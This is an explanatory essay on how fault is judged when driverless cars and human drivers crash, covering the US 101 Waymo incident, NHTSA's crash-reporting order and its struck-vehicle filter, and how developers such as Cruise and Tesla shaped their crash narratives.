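# Who is at fault when a self-driving car and a human crash, and the developer writes the report

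## What happens in these crashes and what fault can mean

A self-driving car drives on public roads with no human at the wheel. Waymo, a sister company of Google, runs by far the largest driverless taxi service in the United States, and its cars sometimes crash. In one recurring kind of crash, the automated car does something cautious that the people around it did not expect, such as braking hard or stopping in a lane of moving traffic, and a human driver reacts badly. Fault is hard to determine when two human drivers collide, and it is harder here because the company that built the automated car usually holds the best recording of the crash and writes the account that everyone else reads.

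A crash in San Francisco in October 2025 shows most of the difficulties. At 9:11 on a rainy Saturday morning, a Waymo carrying a passenger drove up a ramp onto US 101 South, near the Golden Gate Bridge. It halted at the stop sign at the entrance, drove about 30 metres in the rightmost lane, and stopped where the road had no shoulder. Two buses and two cars came off the ramp behind it and passed it on the left without trouble. After the Waymo had been stopped for two minutes and 18 seconds, a white Honda SUV came off the ramp and moved into the lane to the Waymo's left, where its front left corner hit the right side of a passing pickup truck. The pickup's driver lost control, and the truck crossed the right lane, broke through the barrier and fell more than 15 feet to the road below. The Waymo did not touch any other vehicle. Its passenger got out, and the car continued down the freeway by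 itself.

Most of these details come from Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*, a tracking site's copy of Waymo's filing with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety agency. The rest come from Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026), a newsletter article. It reports that two people in the pickup complained to police of back pain and declined a trip to hospital. It also explains why the Waymo stopped, which Waymo left out of its filing. A routing error had sent the car onto a freeway, though it was not qualified for freeways, and it could not continue.

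Two details are hard to reconcile with that explanation. Waymo answered "Yes" on the form when asked whether the car was within its operational design domain, the roads and conditions for which a developer has designed its system. Waymo may have meant the domain of its driving software in general rather than the clearance of that one car, but the form doesn't make this clear. The car also continued after the pickup had gone over the edge, although according to the explanation it could not.

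Waymo's fleet includes some cars capable of driverless freeway operation and others that are not, according to a 2026 recall filing that NHTSA published. The recall covered the freeway-capable cars, which could enter construction zones and drive through them at speed. In November 2026, the California Department of Motor Vehicles called Waymo's driverless freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety" because of this problem, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Waymo then paused freeway rides nationwide, as Sataua (2026) reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*. Waymo's cars have therefore failed on freeways by driving through areas they should have stayed out of, as well as by stopping when they should have kept moving.

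### Five questions about one crash

People who ask "whose fault was it?" may be asking any of five things: who struck whom, who contributed to the crash, who could have avoided it, who fell short of the care they owed, or who has to pay. On US 101, these questions do not all have the same answer.

The SUV struck the pickup, so the SUV was the striking vehicle, the pickup was the struck vehicle, and the Waymo was neither. These terms describe which vehicle hit which, not who was to blame, and an investigator can often determine them from the dents. A driver who cuts in front of another car and brakes hard can cause a crash in which his own car is the struck vehicle.

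A party contributed to a crash if its behaviour was one of the causes, whether or not it was to blame. The usual test is whether the crash would have happened without that behaviour. If the Waymo had not been stationary in the right lane, the SUV's driver would have had no obstacle to steer round just past the ramp, so the Waymo clearly contributed even though nothing touched it. In its crash-reporting order, NHTSA similarly counts a car as involved in a crash if it contributed to someone else's collision, or if somebody alleges that it did.

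Contribution is an easy test to meet. The SUV driver's lane change, the pickup driver's choice of lane and, strictly, the passenger's decision to order a ride that morning all meet it too. Finding that a car contributed therefore shows little more than that it belongs in the inquiry.

Avoidability is the narrower question of whether a party could have prevented the crash by behaving as some stated reference driver would. Four vehicles, two of them buses, got around the Waymo safely, which is some evidence that an ordinary driver could, though not strong evidence. The SUV's driver had a pickup alongside, and Waymo did not record in the free-text narrative of its report whether the other four drivers had traffic beside them when they pulled out.

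Whether the Waymo could have prevented the crash depends on how far back the analyst looks. In the last seconds before the impact it was parked and could do nothing, so an analyst who begins at the SUV's lane change will find that only the humans had a chance to prevent the crash. Two minutes earlier the Waymo could have kept moving, as it did afterwards, and a little before that it could have stayed off the freeway by taking the correct route. An analyst who begins at the foot of the ramp will therefore find that Waymo had several chances.

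Fault is a judgment that someone fell short of the care or conduct required of them, so it depends on a standard as well as facts. The SUV's driver moved into a space that a truck already occupied, and it is hard to think of a standard that permits this. But Understanding AI's reporters also counted Waymo's stop as a mistake, because drivers should not stop on a freeway, especially just past an entrance ramp or where there is no shoulder. The SUV's driver and Waymo can both be at fault. On Waymo's side no individual drove badly, so any fault lies in how the company routed the car and what it designed the car to do when it reached a road it could not use.

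Which standard to apply to a machine is open to dispute. Understanding AI asked the law professor Bryant Walker Smith how to judge a Waymo that another vehicle hit in a San Francisco no-stopping zone. He suggested asking either whether it was lawful to stop there or whether a taxi would have stopped there. Taxis often stop where they shouldn't, so some illegal stops would pass the taxi test. On US 101 the choice hardly matters, because no taxi driver who had taken a wrong turn would stay stopped in the right lane of a freeway for two minutes.

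Liability, the legal duty to pay for harm, can exist without fault. An employer may have to pay for harm a careless employee caused, even though the employer did nothing wrong. A careless driver who harms nobody is at fault but not liable. California's rules on dividing damages determine who owes what to the people in the pickup, and the answers to the other four questions do not settle it.

### Who was driving

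Whether the driver took enough care depends on who the driver was, and that depends on the kind of automation. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) sets out the scale engineers use, which comes from SAE International, a standards body. A Level 1 system helps with either steering or speed, but not both at once. A Level 2 system handles both together in some circumstances while the human stays fully engaged. Level 2 is the "driver assistance" now common in new cars, and the human supervising it remains the driver.

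From Level 3 up, a car has an automated driving system (ADS), hardware and software that can together perform the whole driving task for a sustained period. At Level 3, a human must still be ready to take over on request. A Level 4 system doesn't need a human ready to take over within the conditions it was designed for, and a Level 5 system isn't limited to particular conditions. Waymo's cars are Level 4, and the people inside them are passengers.

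The difference between Level 2 and Level 4 matters a lot for fault. Suppose a Level 2 car brakes for no reason and the car behind hits it. Someone in the front seat was supposed to be supervising, so the crash involves that person's lapse as well as the software's error. At Level 4 no one has that job, so the questions you would ask a driver, such as whether they were looking and why they stopped there, have to go to the company.

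The distinction between human and software driving is less clear in test vehicles, because NHTSA treats a system as an ADS whether or not a safety driver sits behind the wheel. In Atlanta in January 2026, according to Understanding AI, software was driving a car for the shuttle company May Mobility when the safety driver fell asleep with his right hand resting on the steering wheel. The software could not steer against his hand, and the car hit a fire hydrant.

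A driverless car may also get help from a person elsewhere. The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry group, defines remote assistance in a best-practice document, AVSC (2023), as guidance or suggestions given from a distance without direct control of the vehicle. The car requests it when it meets a situation it wasn't designed to handle. The British standards body, BSI (2023), defines a remote driver as someone who steers, brakes, accelerates or watches the road ready to intervene, from somewhere out of sight of the car. BSI applies the term "remote operator" even to someone who only gives advice, but it is clearer to reserve that term for a person who drives and to call the adviser a remote assistant.

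An SAE committee member interviewed in Autonomous Vehicle Engineering (2021) made the same distinction using the example of a car that has to pass something. If a person far away drives the car, that is remote driving and the car counts as Level 3. If the person sends instructions and the car passes on its own, that is remote assistance and the car is Level 4.

In January 2026, a Waymo hit a child who was crossing a street in Santa Monica. According to the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal crash investigator, a Waymo remote assistance agent in Novi, Michigan, called 911 and later gave the car directions to move to the curb, but the car did the driving.

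A remote operator's mistake can be judged as a driver's mistake. A remote assistant who gives bad advice, or gives none in time, contributes to a crash without driving. Whether the assistant was also at fault depends on the company's instructions and how many cars it gave each assistant to watch. On US 101 the Waymo stood in a live lane for more than two minutes, and Waymo did not state in its narrative whether anyone at the company knew. Remote help does not always get a car moving. In March 2026 a passenger in Miami wrote on Reddit that a Waymo had braked abruptly at the edge of its service area and blocked a highway on-ramp for 45 minutes, until a tow truck came.

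### The rear-end crash

Understanding AI went through Waymo's reports from mid-August 2025 to mid-March 2026 and picked out 78 crashes of driverless cars that caused an injury or set off an airbag. Only two involved no contact with the Waymo. In 48, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. In 12, a vehicle hit a stopped Waymo from some other direction. In another 12, the Waymo was moving when the other party crashed into it or across its path. The reporters found the fault mixed or unclear in the last four. Waymo's cars probably drove more than 100 million miles in those seven months.

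Rear-end crashes are the standard mixed case because it is easy to see which car hit the other but often hard to tell why. Most people blame the driver behind, who should have left room to stop, but the car in front controlled when and how hard it braked.

In half of the 48 crashes, the Waymo was stopped at a stop sign or a traffic light, and it is difficult to see what it should have done differently. That category is broad, though, since it could include both a car that had waited a full minute and one that had stopped an instant before. In another 13 crashes, a driver ran into a moving Waymo. Six drivers hit one that was yielding, and four hit one that had stopped for a passenger to get in or out. In the remaining crash, a speeding car ran into a line of stopped vehicles that included a Waymo.

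Rear-end crashes can happen in very different circumstances. In San Mateo, according to another Platform Aeronaut copy of a Waymo report, a Waymo stopped one night at a junction where the traffic lights were out, and a car hit it from behind. Any careful driver would have stopped there. In Phoenix, a Waymo braked and changed lanes because a dog had entered the road, and the vehicle behind hit it. Understanding AI's reporters thought the sudden braking might have surprised the other driver. Elsewhere, a Waymo stopped after detecting "a potential nearby emergency vehicle" that may not have existed, and another driver rear-ended it.

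All three Waymos were hit from behind, and the following driver may well have been at fault each time. The Waymo contributed almost nothing to the San Mateo crash, but it contributed a great deal to another of the crashes if there was no emergency vehicle. A human who follows too closely is at fault even if the car ahead brakes for something that isn't there, but the developer still has a braking problem to fix.

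Sometimes the effect reaches vehicles further back. Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* on another October 2025 collision in San Francisco describes a Waymo that stopped in its lane with its left signal on, waiting to move into a turning lane. A car stopped behind it, then an SUV behind the car. Waymo reported an allegation that its vehicle had contributed to a collision between two SUVs. This seems to be Understanding AI's other no-contact case, in which someone ran into a vehicle two places behind a Waymo. The Waymo's role seems small because two drivers had already stopped in time, but its behaviour would still count as a cause if the test is whether the crash would have happened without it.

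These crashes can be fatal. According to Understanding AI, a Waymo was pulling off the road into a parking lot in September 2025 when a motorcycle hit it from behind. The impact threw the rider in front of another car, and the rider died in hospital.

### Who holds the evidence

After a crash, each party has a different part of the evidence, and the developer has the most. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* explains that automated driving systems typically carry several sensors and cameras and record and transmit data well, so their makers can report a crash quickly and in detail. Makers of Level 2 cars often know much less, because private owners have the cars, the recording may be poor, and the manufacturer may never hear of a crash unless the owner contacts them.

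Police have evidence from the scene and the statements people made there. The California Highway Patrol investigated the US 101 crash. Insurers collect photographs, repair bills and interviews, and mostly keep them private. The other driver knows what they saw and were paying attention to, which no sensor on the automated car can record, but also has an obvious reason to slant their account. Neither Waymo's narrative nor Understanding AI's article includes the Honda driver's version.

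The developer's account of a crash usually becomes the public one because it is the one that gets published. Companies must file crash reports with NHTSA, which publishes their narratives unedited except for redactions, and journalists and researchers work from those narratives. Understanding AI judged that human mistakes caused the overwhelming majority of the 78 crashes. I see no reason to think the reporters misread the reports, but they were relying on Waymo's descriptions of the other drivers. In its US 101 narrative, Waymo reported to the second how long the car had stood and counted the vehicles that passed it safely, but left out the routing error that had put the car in their way.

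A developer can also give its account directly to the public, as Waymo did after the Santa Monica crash. Waymo wrote in *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) that the child came out suddenly from behind a tall SUV and that its car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. NTSB investigators, who had video, also put the car's speed at 17 mph. Understanding AI added that it was drop-off time at an elementary school and that the crash happened 40 feet from a school zone with a 15 mph limit. These details don't contradict Waymo's figures, but they bear on whether 17 mph was a careful speed.

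Waymo publishes enough about its crashes for outsiders to debate them, and because it discloses the most, it also draws the most criticism. Tesla redacts the narratives in its reports to NHTSA, so outsiders can say very little about its robotaxi crashes. The Chinese government releases no crash data, and Steven Shladover, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, told Understanding AI that censors take down posts from the public about such crashes.

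It works best to judge one of these crashes in a fixed order. The first step is to look at what the developer had to report and which labels it chose, allowing for bias because the developer has a stake in how the crash is judged. The second is to ask what the human could have done and whether the car's cautious driving made sense. Only then is it time to divide responsibility, both in law and in everyday blame. If a developer makes a claim about hundreds of crashes, they also need to be classified in a way that outsiders can check and that doesn't rely on the developer's own verdicts.

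## What developers must report, and how their labels decide it

When a driverless car crashes in the United States, its developer is the first to decide whether the crash enters the public record. NHTSA's reporting order sets the rules for that decision. NHTSA issued the order in June 2021 and has amended it three times, and the latest amendment took effect on 16 June 2025. The order applies only to the companies NHTSA has named, of which there were 106 in May 2026, and not to private drivers. A company that reports late, incompletely or untruthfully risks a civil penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day.

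NHTSA collects the reports to find defects that it can investigate and have the maker fix. It does not use them to decide who was at fault, and the form has no field for fault. For minor crashes, though, whether a developer must report depends on which vehicle hit which, and people easily mistake that for a question about blame.

### Which crashes count

A crash comes under the order if the automated system was on at any point from 30 seconds before the crash began until it ended. An attempt to switch the system on also counts, even if the car rejected it. Without this window, a crash would fall outside the order if the system gave control back to a human one second before impact. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), the carmakers' trade association, asked for the five-second window used in European rules. NHTSA kept 30 seconds because handing over control takes time and drivers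 can be confused about who is driving. Crashes within this window can include ones where a human was steering at impact, so the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS, 2026) asked NHTSA to record which level of automation was in use immediately before impact.

NHTSA defines a crash as a physical impact between a vehicle and another road user or property that causes, or allegedly causes, any damage, injury or death. The automated car need not touch anything, as with the Waymo on US 101. It is enough that its steering, braking, acceleration or "other operational performance" contributed, or allegedly contributed, to someone else's impact. If a robotaxi brakes for no reason and the driver behind stops in time, there is no impact, so the developer does not have to report it, however often it happens. NHTSA has declined to add near misses to the order because of the extra work for companies.

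The deadline runs from the day the company has notice, which means information from any source and in any form, including a news story, a customer's complaint or a lawsuit. The information counts even if the company hasn't verified it, because NHTSA wants reports while the evidence is fresh.

Consumer Reports (2026) argued that this rule rewards companies for not finding out about crashes. Ford collected data from cars using its BlueCruise driver assistance, but had not designed the data stream to transmit crash information. It learned of a fatal crash in San Antonio two weeks later, from a social media post, and of another in Philadelphia after a month, when federal investigators called. Consumer Reports wanted companies to have a duty to identify and report crashes wherever they have the technical means to monitor their cars. NHTSA replied that its definition already covers information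 from any source. It does, but this doesn't answer the objection, because a company can satisfy the definition without looking for crashes.

The gap is widest for privately owned Level 2 cars. A robotaxi company will usually know at once that something hit its car, but it is less likely to know that two drivers collided some way behind the car because it had stopped.

### Five days, a month, or no report

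A developer has five calendar days to report a crash in which someone was killed or taken to hospital for treatment, a vulnerable road user was hit, or an airbag deployed. For an ADS, the same deadline applies if a vehicle was towed away. Vulnerable road users are people who are not in a motor vehicle with more than three wheels, including pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. It doesn't matter which vehicle was towed, had its airbag deploy or carried the injured person. The pickup that fell from US 101 almost certainly had to be towed, so that crash would have met the towing test even though the Waymo drove on.

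Most of these tests apply regardless of who hit whom. If a driver runs into the back of a robotaxi and an airbag goes off, the developer must report it. The test for vulnerable road users is the exception because it requires that a vehicle struck the person. Read literally, it doesn't cover a cyclist who rides into a stationary robotaxi and is only bruised.

Less serious crashes involving an ADS go into a monthly report, due on the fifteenth of the following month. If the developer reasonably expects property damage to exceed $1,000, it must report the crash regardless of which vehicle struck the other. At $1,000 or less, it must report only if the automated car was the sole vehicle involved or struck another vehicle or object, so it need not report a crash in which another vehicle struck the automated car.

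That last rule is the struck-vehicle filter. When a car brakes unexpectedly, the usual result is a rear-end collision, often at low speed. The filter removes the cheaper of these crashes from the federal record.

Three invented crashes show how the rules work. In each of them nobody goes to hospital, no airbag opens and every car drives away.

In one case, a robotaxi brakes hard for a plastic bag and the car behind dents its bumper, causing $800 of damage. This is a crash under NHTSA's definition, the driving system was on, and the developer knows about it. But because the damage is below the threshold, two vehicles were involved, and the robotaxi didn't strike anything, the developer files no report, even if the braking was plainly unnecessary.

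In another, a robotaxi creeps forward at a red light and taps the car in front, again causing $800 of damage. The developer must include this in its monthly report because the robotaxi was the striking vehicle.

In the last one, a robotaxi stops in a live lane and a driver swerving round it hits a third car. The robotaxi counts as involved only if its stop contributed to the collision or somebody alleges that it did, so the developer's own view of the stop matters when nobody has complained. If the robotaxi is involved, the developer must report the crash if the damage is $3,000 but not if it is $800, because the robotaxi neither struck anything nor crashed alone.

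| Invented crash | Before 16 June 2025 | Since 16 June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Another car hits the robotaxi, $800 damage | Report | No report |
| The robotaxi hits another car, $800 damage | Report | Monthly report |
| Two other cars collide because of the robotaxi, $800 damage | Report | No report |
| Two other cars collide because of the robotaxi, $3,000 damage | Report | Monthly report |

The developer also estimates the damage, and the order gives no method for doing so. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation pointed out that a fender bender can easily cost more than $1,000 on a car covered in sensors. If so, many light rear-end crashes still reach NHTSA despite the $1,000 threshold. Outsiders can't check this, because they never see the crashes that a company estimates at under $1,000.

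The order requires no monthly report for driver assistance. Suppose a Level 2 car brakes for a shadow and the car behind hits it, causing $5,000 of damage to it. The manufacturer doesn't have to report the crash unless it meets one of the tests for a serious crash, and for Level 2 cars those tests don't include towing. The federal record is therefore a poor place to look for crashes caused by driver-assistance systems that brake without reason.

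### NHTSA's case for the filter

In *Comments of the American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators* (2026), state motor vehicle agencies objected to the change, calling it an "at-fault filter". They argue that an automated car that fails to avoid a foreseeable collision may have a defect even if someone else started the collision. An investigator can learn little from one dented bumper, but repeated minor collisions at one kind of junction could be the earliest sign of a software fault.

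AAMVA misread one part of the rule, thinking that a crash goes in the monthly report only if it causes more than $1,000 in damage and the robotaxi was either the only vehicle involved or the one that hit the other. Either condition is enough. If another car hits a robotaxi and causes $1,500 in damage, the developer must still report the crash. AAMVA's argument still holds for crashes with less than $1,000 in damage.

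The phrase "at-fault filter" also slightly overstates what NHTSA's filter does, because the filter depends only on which vehicle struck the other. If a robotaxi cuts across another car's path and that car lightly hits its door, the filter excludes that crash too, although the robotaxi caused it.

In May 2026, NHTSA answered its critics in *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), a notice about renewing the paperwork approval that the order needs from the White House budget office. The agency said it had designed the limits to filter out many incidents in which another vehicle struck a stationary automated car. After reading thousands of reports since 2021, it believed that fender benders were less likely to give it something to act on, and it wanted to focus on severe crashes.

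The agency also recognised that automated technology "can contribute to incidents even when the subject vehicle is stationary". It answered that developers must still report the more severe of these crashes, and that it also uses consumer complaints and media reports. Manufacturers have a separate duty to tell NHTSA about any safety defect.

NHTSA is in a good position to know which reports have led to investigations, and a small agency can't follow up every minor crash. But its rule excludes more crashes than its defence covers. A robotaxi that brakes from 30 mph to 10 mph and is lightly hit from behind is left out of the monthly report, just as a stationary one is. NHTSA gave injury as an example of what keeps a crash in the record, but under the order an injury counts only if someone goes to hospital, so a passenger who goes home with a sore neck doesn't count. NHTSA's fallback sources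 are also weaker for robotaxis. Its complaint form is written for vehicle owners, and the owner of a robotaxi is usually a company.

The better argument for a filter is that human drivers don't report small bumps either, so leaving those out makes it easier to compare robotaxis with people. For such a comparison, researchers at IIHS first discarded 25% of the unique records in NHTSA's data because the incident was off public roads, a human was driving, or it wasn't a crash. They then judged 78% of the rest to be less severe than what people typically report to police, which left about one record in six.

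The current order does not suit that purpose either, because it drops small crashes in which the automated car was struck but keeps those in which it struck something. Ending all reports below $1,000, as the Alliance for Automotive Innovation proposed, would at least treat both kinds alike. Requiring all of them would help find defects. As a compromise, IIHS suggested a shorter form for minor crashes, which would preserve the evidence with less paperwork.

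### What the developer writes on the form

For each reportable crash, the developer fills in a web form with the place, time, road type, weather, damage and injuries, whether the car was within its operational design domain, how each vehicle was moving, which parts of each were hit, and a free-text narrative. NHTSA defines these fields in a data dictionary, *Standing General Order 2021-01 Incident Report* (2025), which still follows the form used before the third amendment.

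Some of the labels describe these crashes poorly. The dictionary's choices for the other vehicle's movement before the crash include "Stopped", "Proceeding Straight", "Changing Lanes" and "Parked", but none for braking. If a developer describes its own car in the same terms, a car that braked hard for a plastic bag would be recorded as proceeding straight or stopped. Researchers looking for unexpected braking won't find it in the coded fields and have to read the narratives.

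The "Crash With" field has a similar problem. It describes what the automated car touched, so it has no obvious entry for a crash like the one on US 101. The field for the person responsible for the driving has a single value for anyone outside the car, whether they were driving remotely or only giving advice. IIHS asked NHTSA to separate the two.

The developer must also state how it first heard of the crash, for instance from the car's own data, a complaint, the police or the media. If the answer is a complaint, the company's own monitoring did not alert it first. In the injury field, the developer must enter the highest severity anyone has alleged, even if it doubts the claim.

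Companies can ask NHTSA to keep three fields confidential as business information: the version of the automated system, whether the car was within its design domain, and the narrative. For the narrative, a company must bracket the specific words it wants withheld and send a supporting letter. NHTSA tells companies to keep such claims narrow, but it withholds the words in any properly filed claim until its chief counsel rules on them. Tesla has used this process extensively to redact its narratives.

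These are the fields an outsider most needs to judge fault. A reader might learn from the narrative that the car braked, and the design domain answer shows whether the developer thinks the car should have been there. IIHS asked NHTSA to stop companies from withholding entire narratives. Consumer Reports argued that the details of a crash on a public road should "rarely, if ever, be considered confidential". NHTSA replied that it is bound by federal law on business secrets and will keep reviewing what companies have marked confidential.

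NHTSA publishes everything else in monthly data files. It removes personal information, including the day of the month and the last six characters of the vehicle's identification number. IIHS complained that NHTSA also removes road names, which other federal crash databases include.

NHTSA estimates that a report takes two hours to prepare: one hour of an engineer's time and 20 minutes each for an engineering manager, a computer manager and a lawyer. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation called the agency's estimates too low, because a company has to examine every crash it hears about to find the reportable ones. Legal review is normal for a document that could end up in court, but it means someone whose job is to protect the company has probably read the crash narrative before the reader sees it.

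Developers must update a five-day report if they receive materially new information about the narrative, the injuries, the car's movement or certain other fields. They have no such duty for monthly reports, though they should tell NHTSA if they discover an error in one. Otherwise, the first report of a minor crash may never be updated.

### California's rules and the planned federal rule

California issues its own permits for driverless cars and collects its own crash reports. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) describes rules the state adopted in April 2026. They expand collision reporting and require companies to report miles driven, system failures, immobilised vehicles and hard braking. Some provisions took effect at once, and others take effect in stages.

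The California DMV's crash form closely follows the federal one. It has the same fields for the narrative and the design domain and the same flags for confidential business information, and it refers companies to NHTSA's dictionary for definitions. This makes state and federal reports easy to compare, but it also means California's records have the same weak labels.

The hard-braking data could include some incidents that the federal filter leaves out. If a robotaxi brakes for a plastic bag in San Francisco and takes $800 of damage, its developer may not have to report the incident to NHTSA but still have to count the braking for California. A Waymo stuck in a freeway lane would very likely count in the immobilisation data. The duties vary with the type of permit and whether the car needs a driver, according to the law-firm blog Inside Global Tech, so the new data won't cover every fleet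 in the same way. Police notices also give investigators an account that the developer didn't write. Since July 2026, officers in California have been able to issue one when they see a driverless car apparently break a traffic law, and the company has 72 hours to respond.

NHTSA described state rules as an "onerous patchwork" that federal policy aims to replace with one national system. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation wants a ban on separate state reporting. That ban could end California's collection of hard-braking data before anyone has learned much from it.

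The federal order is temporary and lasts three years from April 2025. NHTSA plans to replace it with a permanent regulation (Regulation Identifier Number 2127-AM63). The law firm Sidley noted that the proposal would largely codify the existing order and might widen its scope. Honigman's *NHTSA to Propose Rule Codifying Crash Reporting Requirements*, a law-firm alert written when the order was still due to expire in April 2026, gave November as NHTSA's date for the proposal. In May 2026 the agency still described the rulemaking as planned. It left the order unchanged, including the filter, and suggested that critics might be able to raise the issue of its scope when a proposal appears.

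### Counting rear-end crashes across June 2025

The older version of the order required companies to report all ADS crashes, according to NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* (2026). Any count of rear-end crashes that spans 16 June 2025 therefore combines crashes reported under two different rules.

Suppose a fleet drives the same distance, equally well, in the year before the change and the year after. Each year, other vehicles hit its cars from behind 100 times, and its cars hit another vehicle 20 times. Of the 100 rear-end crashes, 40 cause less than $1,000 of damage and meet none of the serious tests. The record has 120 crashes for the first year and 80 for the second. Rear-end hits appear to have fallen by 40%, although the actual number is the same. A developer could divide these figures by its mileage and present the result as a safety improvement without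 stating anything false.

The filter can also make a developer look worse. Other vehicles hit the robotaxi in 83% of the fleet's reported crashes in the first year and 75% in the second, so it looks as though the robotaxis have begun to hit other road users more often.

These numbers are invented, and the real size of the drop depends on how many light hits companies judge to have caused less than $1,000 in damage. Other changes took effect on the same day. Two companies connected with the same car, such as a developer and a fleet operator, no longer both have to report a crash unless one of them has different information. The fast-track test for vulnerable road users used to cover any crash involving one, but now applies only if a vehicle struck one. NHTSA keeps the data from before and after the change in separate files, a sign that researchers shouldn't simply combine them.

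A fairer comparison uses only crashes that both versions of the order capture in nearly the same way, such as those in which an airbag opened, someone went to hospital or a vehicle needed towing. This leaves out light rear-end hits, so it can't show whether unexpected braking has become more or less common. Understanding AI's count of 48 rear-end crashes isn't affected by the June 2025 change, because all its reports came afterward, and it covers only crashes with an injury or an opened airbag. It could still miss a few, because a developer need not report a crash in which another driver hits its car, does $800 of damage and leaves a passenger with a stiff neck.

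## How a developer's account of a crash can lean

A developer filling in NHTSA's crash form could lose money, customers or its permission to operate because of the crash it is describing. It can slant the description in its favor without writing anything false. It also has good reasons to be thorough, and whether those reasons prevail depends a lot on how likely anyone is to check.

### What a developer stands to lose

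After a car run by Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco in October 2023, California regulators took away the company's licence. Cruise stopped driverless operations nationwide and recalled all 950 of its cars (Fortune, 2024). A company usually faces none of this when a human driver is at fault, so it would much rather have a crash understood that way.

Lawsuits push in the same direction. What a developer writes for NHTSA can be shown to a jury, and juries can split the blame, as one did in the Benavides trial in Florida when it held Tesla partly responsible for a death. According to Gizmodo's *Another Tesla on Autopilot Stopped on Freeway, Driver Died*, Tesla also faces a class action over "phantom braking", in which its cars slow or stop for no apparent reason. A company facing that claim has little incentive to report that its car braked without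 cause.

Companies also worry about rivals. Electrek, a news site about electric vehicles, reports in *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 ‘Robotaxi’ crashes* that Tesla argued it would "suffer financial harm" if its crash data became public, because competitors could use the data to judge how far its automated driving had come.

The main deterrent to a slanted account is a fine. NHTSA (2025) reminded Tesla in an October letter that fines for a related series of daily violations can reach $139,356,994. Cruise, whose case is the best known, paid NHTSA about 1% of that maximum.

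The developer also knows that a regulator or a court can demand its sensor logs. An account that the video contradicts may do more damage than the crash did. But getting the logs can take a long time. In an Australian case about phantom braking, the judge suggested appointing an independent auditor to go through Tesla's engineering systems because the company had been slow to hand over evidence.

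These reasons for candour are strongest after a serious crash, when investigators will probably ask for the video. Hardly anyone asks for it when the only damage is a dented bumper. Waymo estimates that 41% of its reported collisions changed each vehicle's speed by less than 1 mph. Many of the crashes in which a human bumps into a cautious robotaxi are this minor, and the developer's description may be the only account of them anyone reads.

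### What Cruise left out

On 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver struck a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise braked but hit her and stopped with her underneath it. Its detection system did not register that she was there. The car then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

A human driver caused the first impact and fled, so Cruise could describe everything up to its car's first stop truthfully and still look fairly good. The car alone caused the second movement. That movement was meant as a precaution, since getting out of traffic after a crash is normally sensible.

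According to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, Cruise employees described the crash to NHTSA on a video call the next morning but did not mention that the car had dragged a pedestrian. They tried to play a recording, but the part that showed the dragging did not play because of technical trouble. That afternoon, Cruise filed the written report then due within a day of a crash, and it also left out the dragging.

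Cruise did give NHTSA the full video on the same day, but it omitted the dragging again from its ten-day report on 11 October. It first described the dragging on the form on 3 November, according to NHTSA's *Consent Order*, the settlement the two sides signed in September 2024. Because the agency already had the video, the omission was unlikely to hide the dragging from its investigators. But the written narrative is what NHTSA publishes, and anyone relying on it would have learned only that a robotaxi couldn't avoid a woman whom someone else had knocked down.

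Cruise paid three penalties over the incident, totaling a little over $2.1 million. It agreed to a $1.5 million civil penalty in the settlement with NHTSA. It admitted a federal criminal charge of providing a false record and paid a $500,000 fine under a deferred prosecution agreement, which lets prosecutors revive the charge if the company breaks its terms within three years. California's Public Utilities Commission had already fined it $112,500 (SFist, 2024).

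Cruise's first report could count as false even if every sentence in it was true. The form called for "pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details", and the description stopped too early to cover them all.

The settlement also revealed that Cruise had reviewed its earlier reports and amended four of them to add details about what its automated system had done. All four described low-speed crashes without severe injuries. NHTSA required the company to write a plan for "objective reporting", which meant presenting the facts in a way that describes the system's role in the crash.

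A full account of a rear-end collision states whether the robotaxi braked, how hard, and why, as well as that another driver hit it. Waymo's report on the US 101 crash falls short of that standard because it omits the routing error, though the omission is milder than those in Cruise's report. The order doesn't specify whether a company must explain why its car stopped, so a company could describe every event without giving the causes.

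### Tesla's seventeen narratives

Tesla opened its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, and for most of a year it was the only company running an automated driving system to withhold the narrative of every crash. In February 2026, Electrek (2026) reported that the Austin cars had been in at least 14 incidents but could not say what had happened in any of them. In May 2026, Tesla refiled its old reports without the confidentiality claims, which made 17 narratives public. They cover crashes from July 2025 to March 2026, and every car had a safety monitor on board.

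Until then outsiders had a count and the coded fields. A few of the crashes show how far those fields could take them.

| Month | What the coded fields gave | What the narrative added |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Fixed object, 8 mph, minor injury | A remote operator drove the car over a curb into a metal fence |
| July 2025 | SUV, 2 mph, injury with hospital visit | The SUV hit the Tesla from behind while it crept forward, yielding to cross traffic |
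| January 2026 | Bus, 0 mph, property damage | A turning city bus sideswiped the Tesla at a red light |
| January 2026 | Fixed object, 9 mph, property damage | A remote operator drove the car into a construction barricade |

In six of the 17 crashes, another road user ran into a stationary Tesla, four times from behind. In two more, another vehicle hit a slow-moving Tesla. One crash involved a dog that ran into the road and later ran off. In the remaining eight, the Tesla hit a stationary object: a fence, a chain, a trailer hitch, a pole, a parked tow truck, a barricade and, twice, a curb.

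Electrek concluded that the autonomous system was not at fault in most of the crashes. That holds for 11 of the 17 if the crash involving a dog and the two involving remote operators are counted as not the system's fault. But Tesla is responsible for its operators as well as its software, and in nearly half the crashes one or the other drove into a stationary object. The same 17 narratives can therefore support a favourable headline about the software or an unfavourable one about the company.

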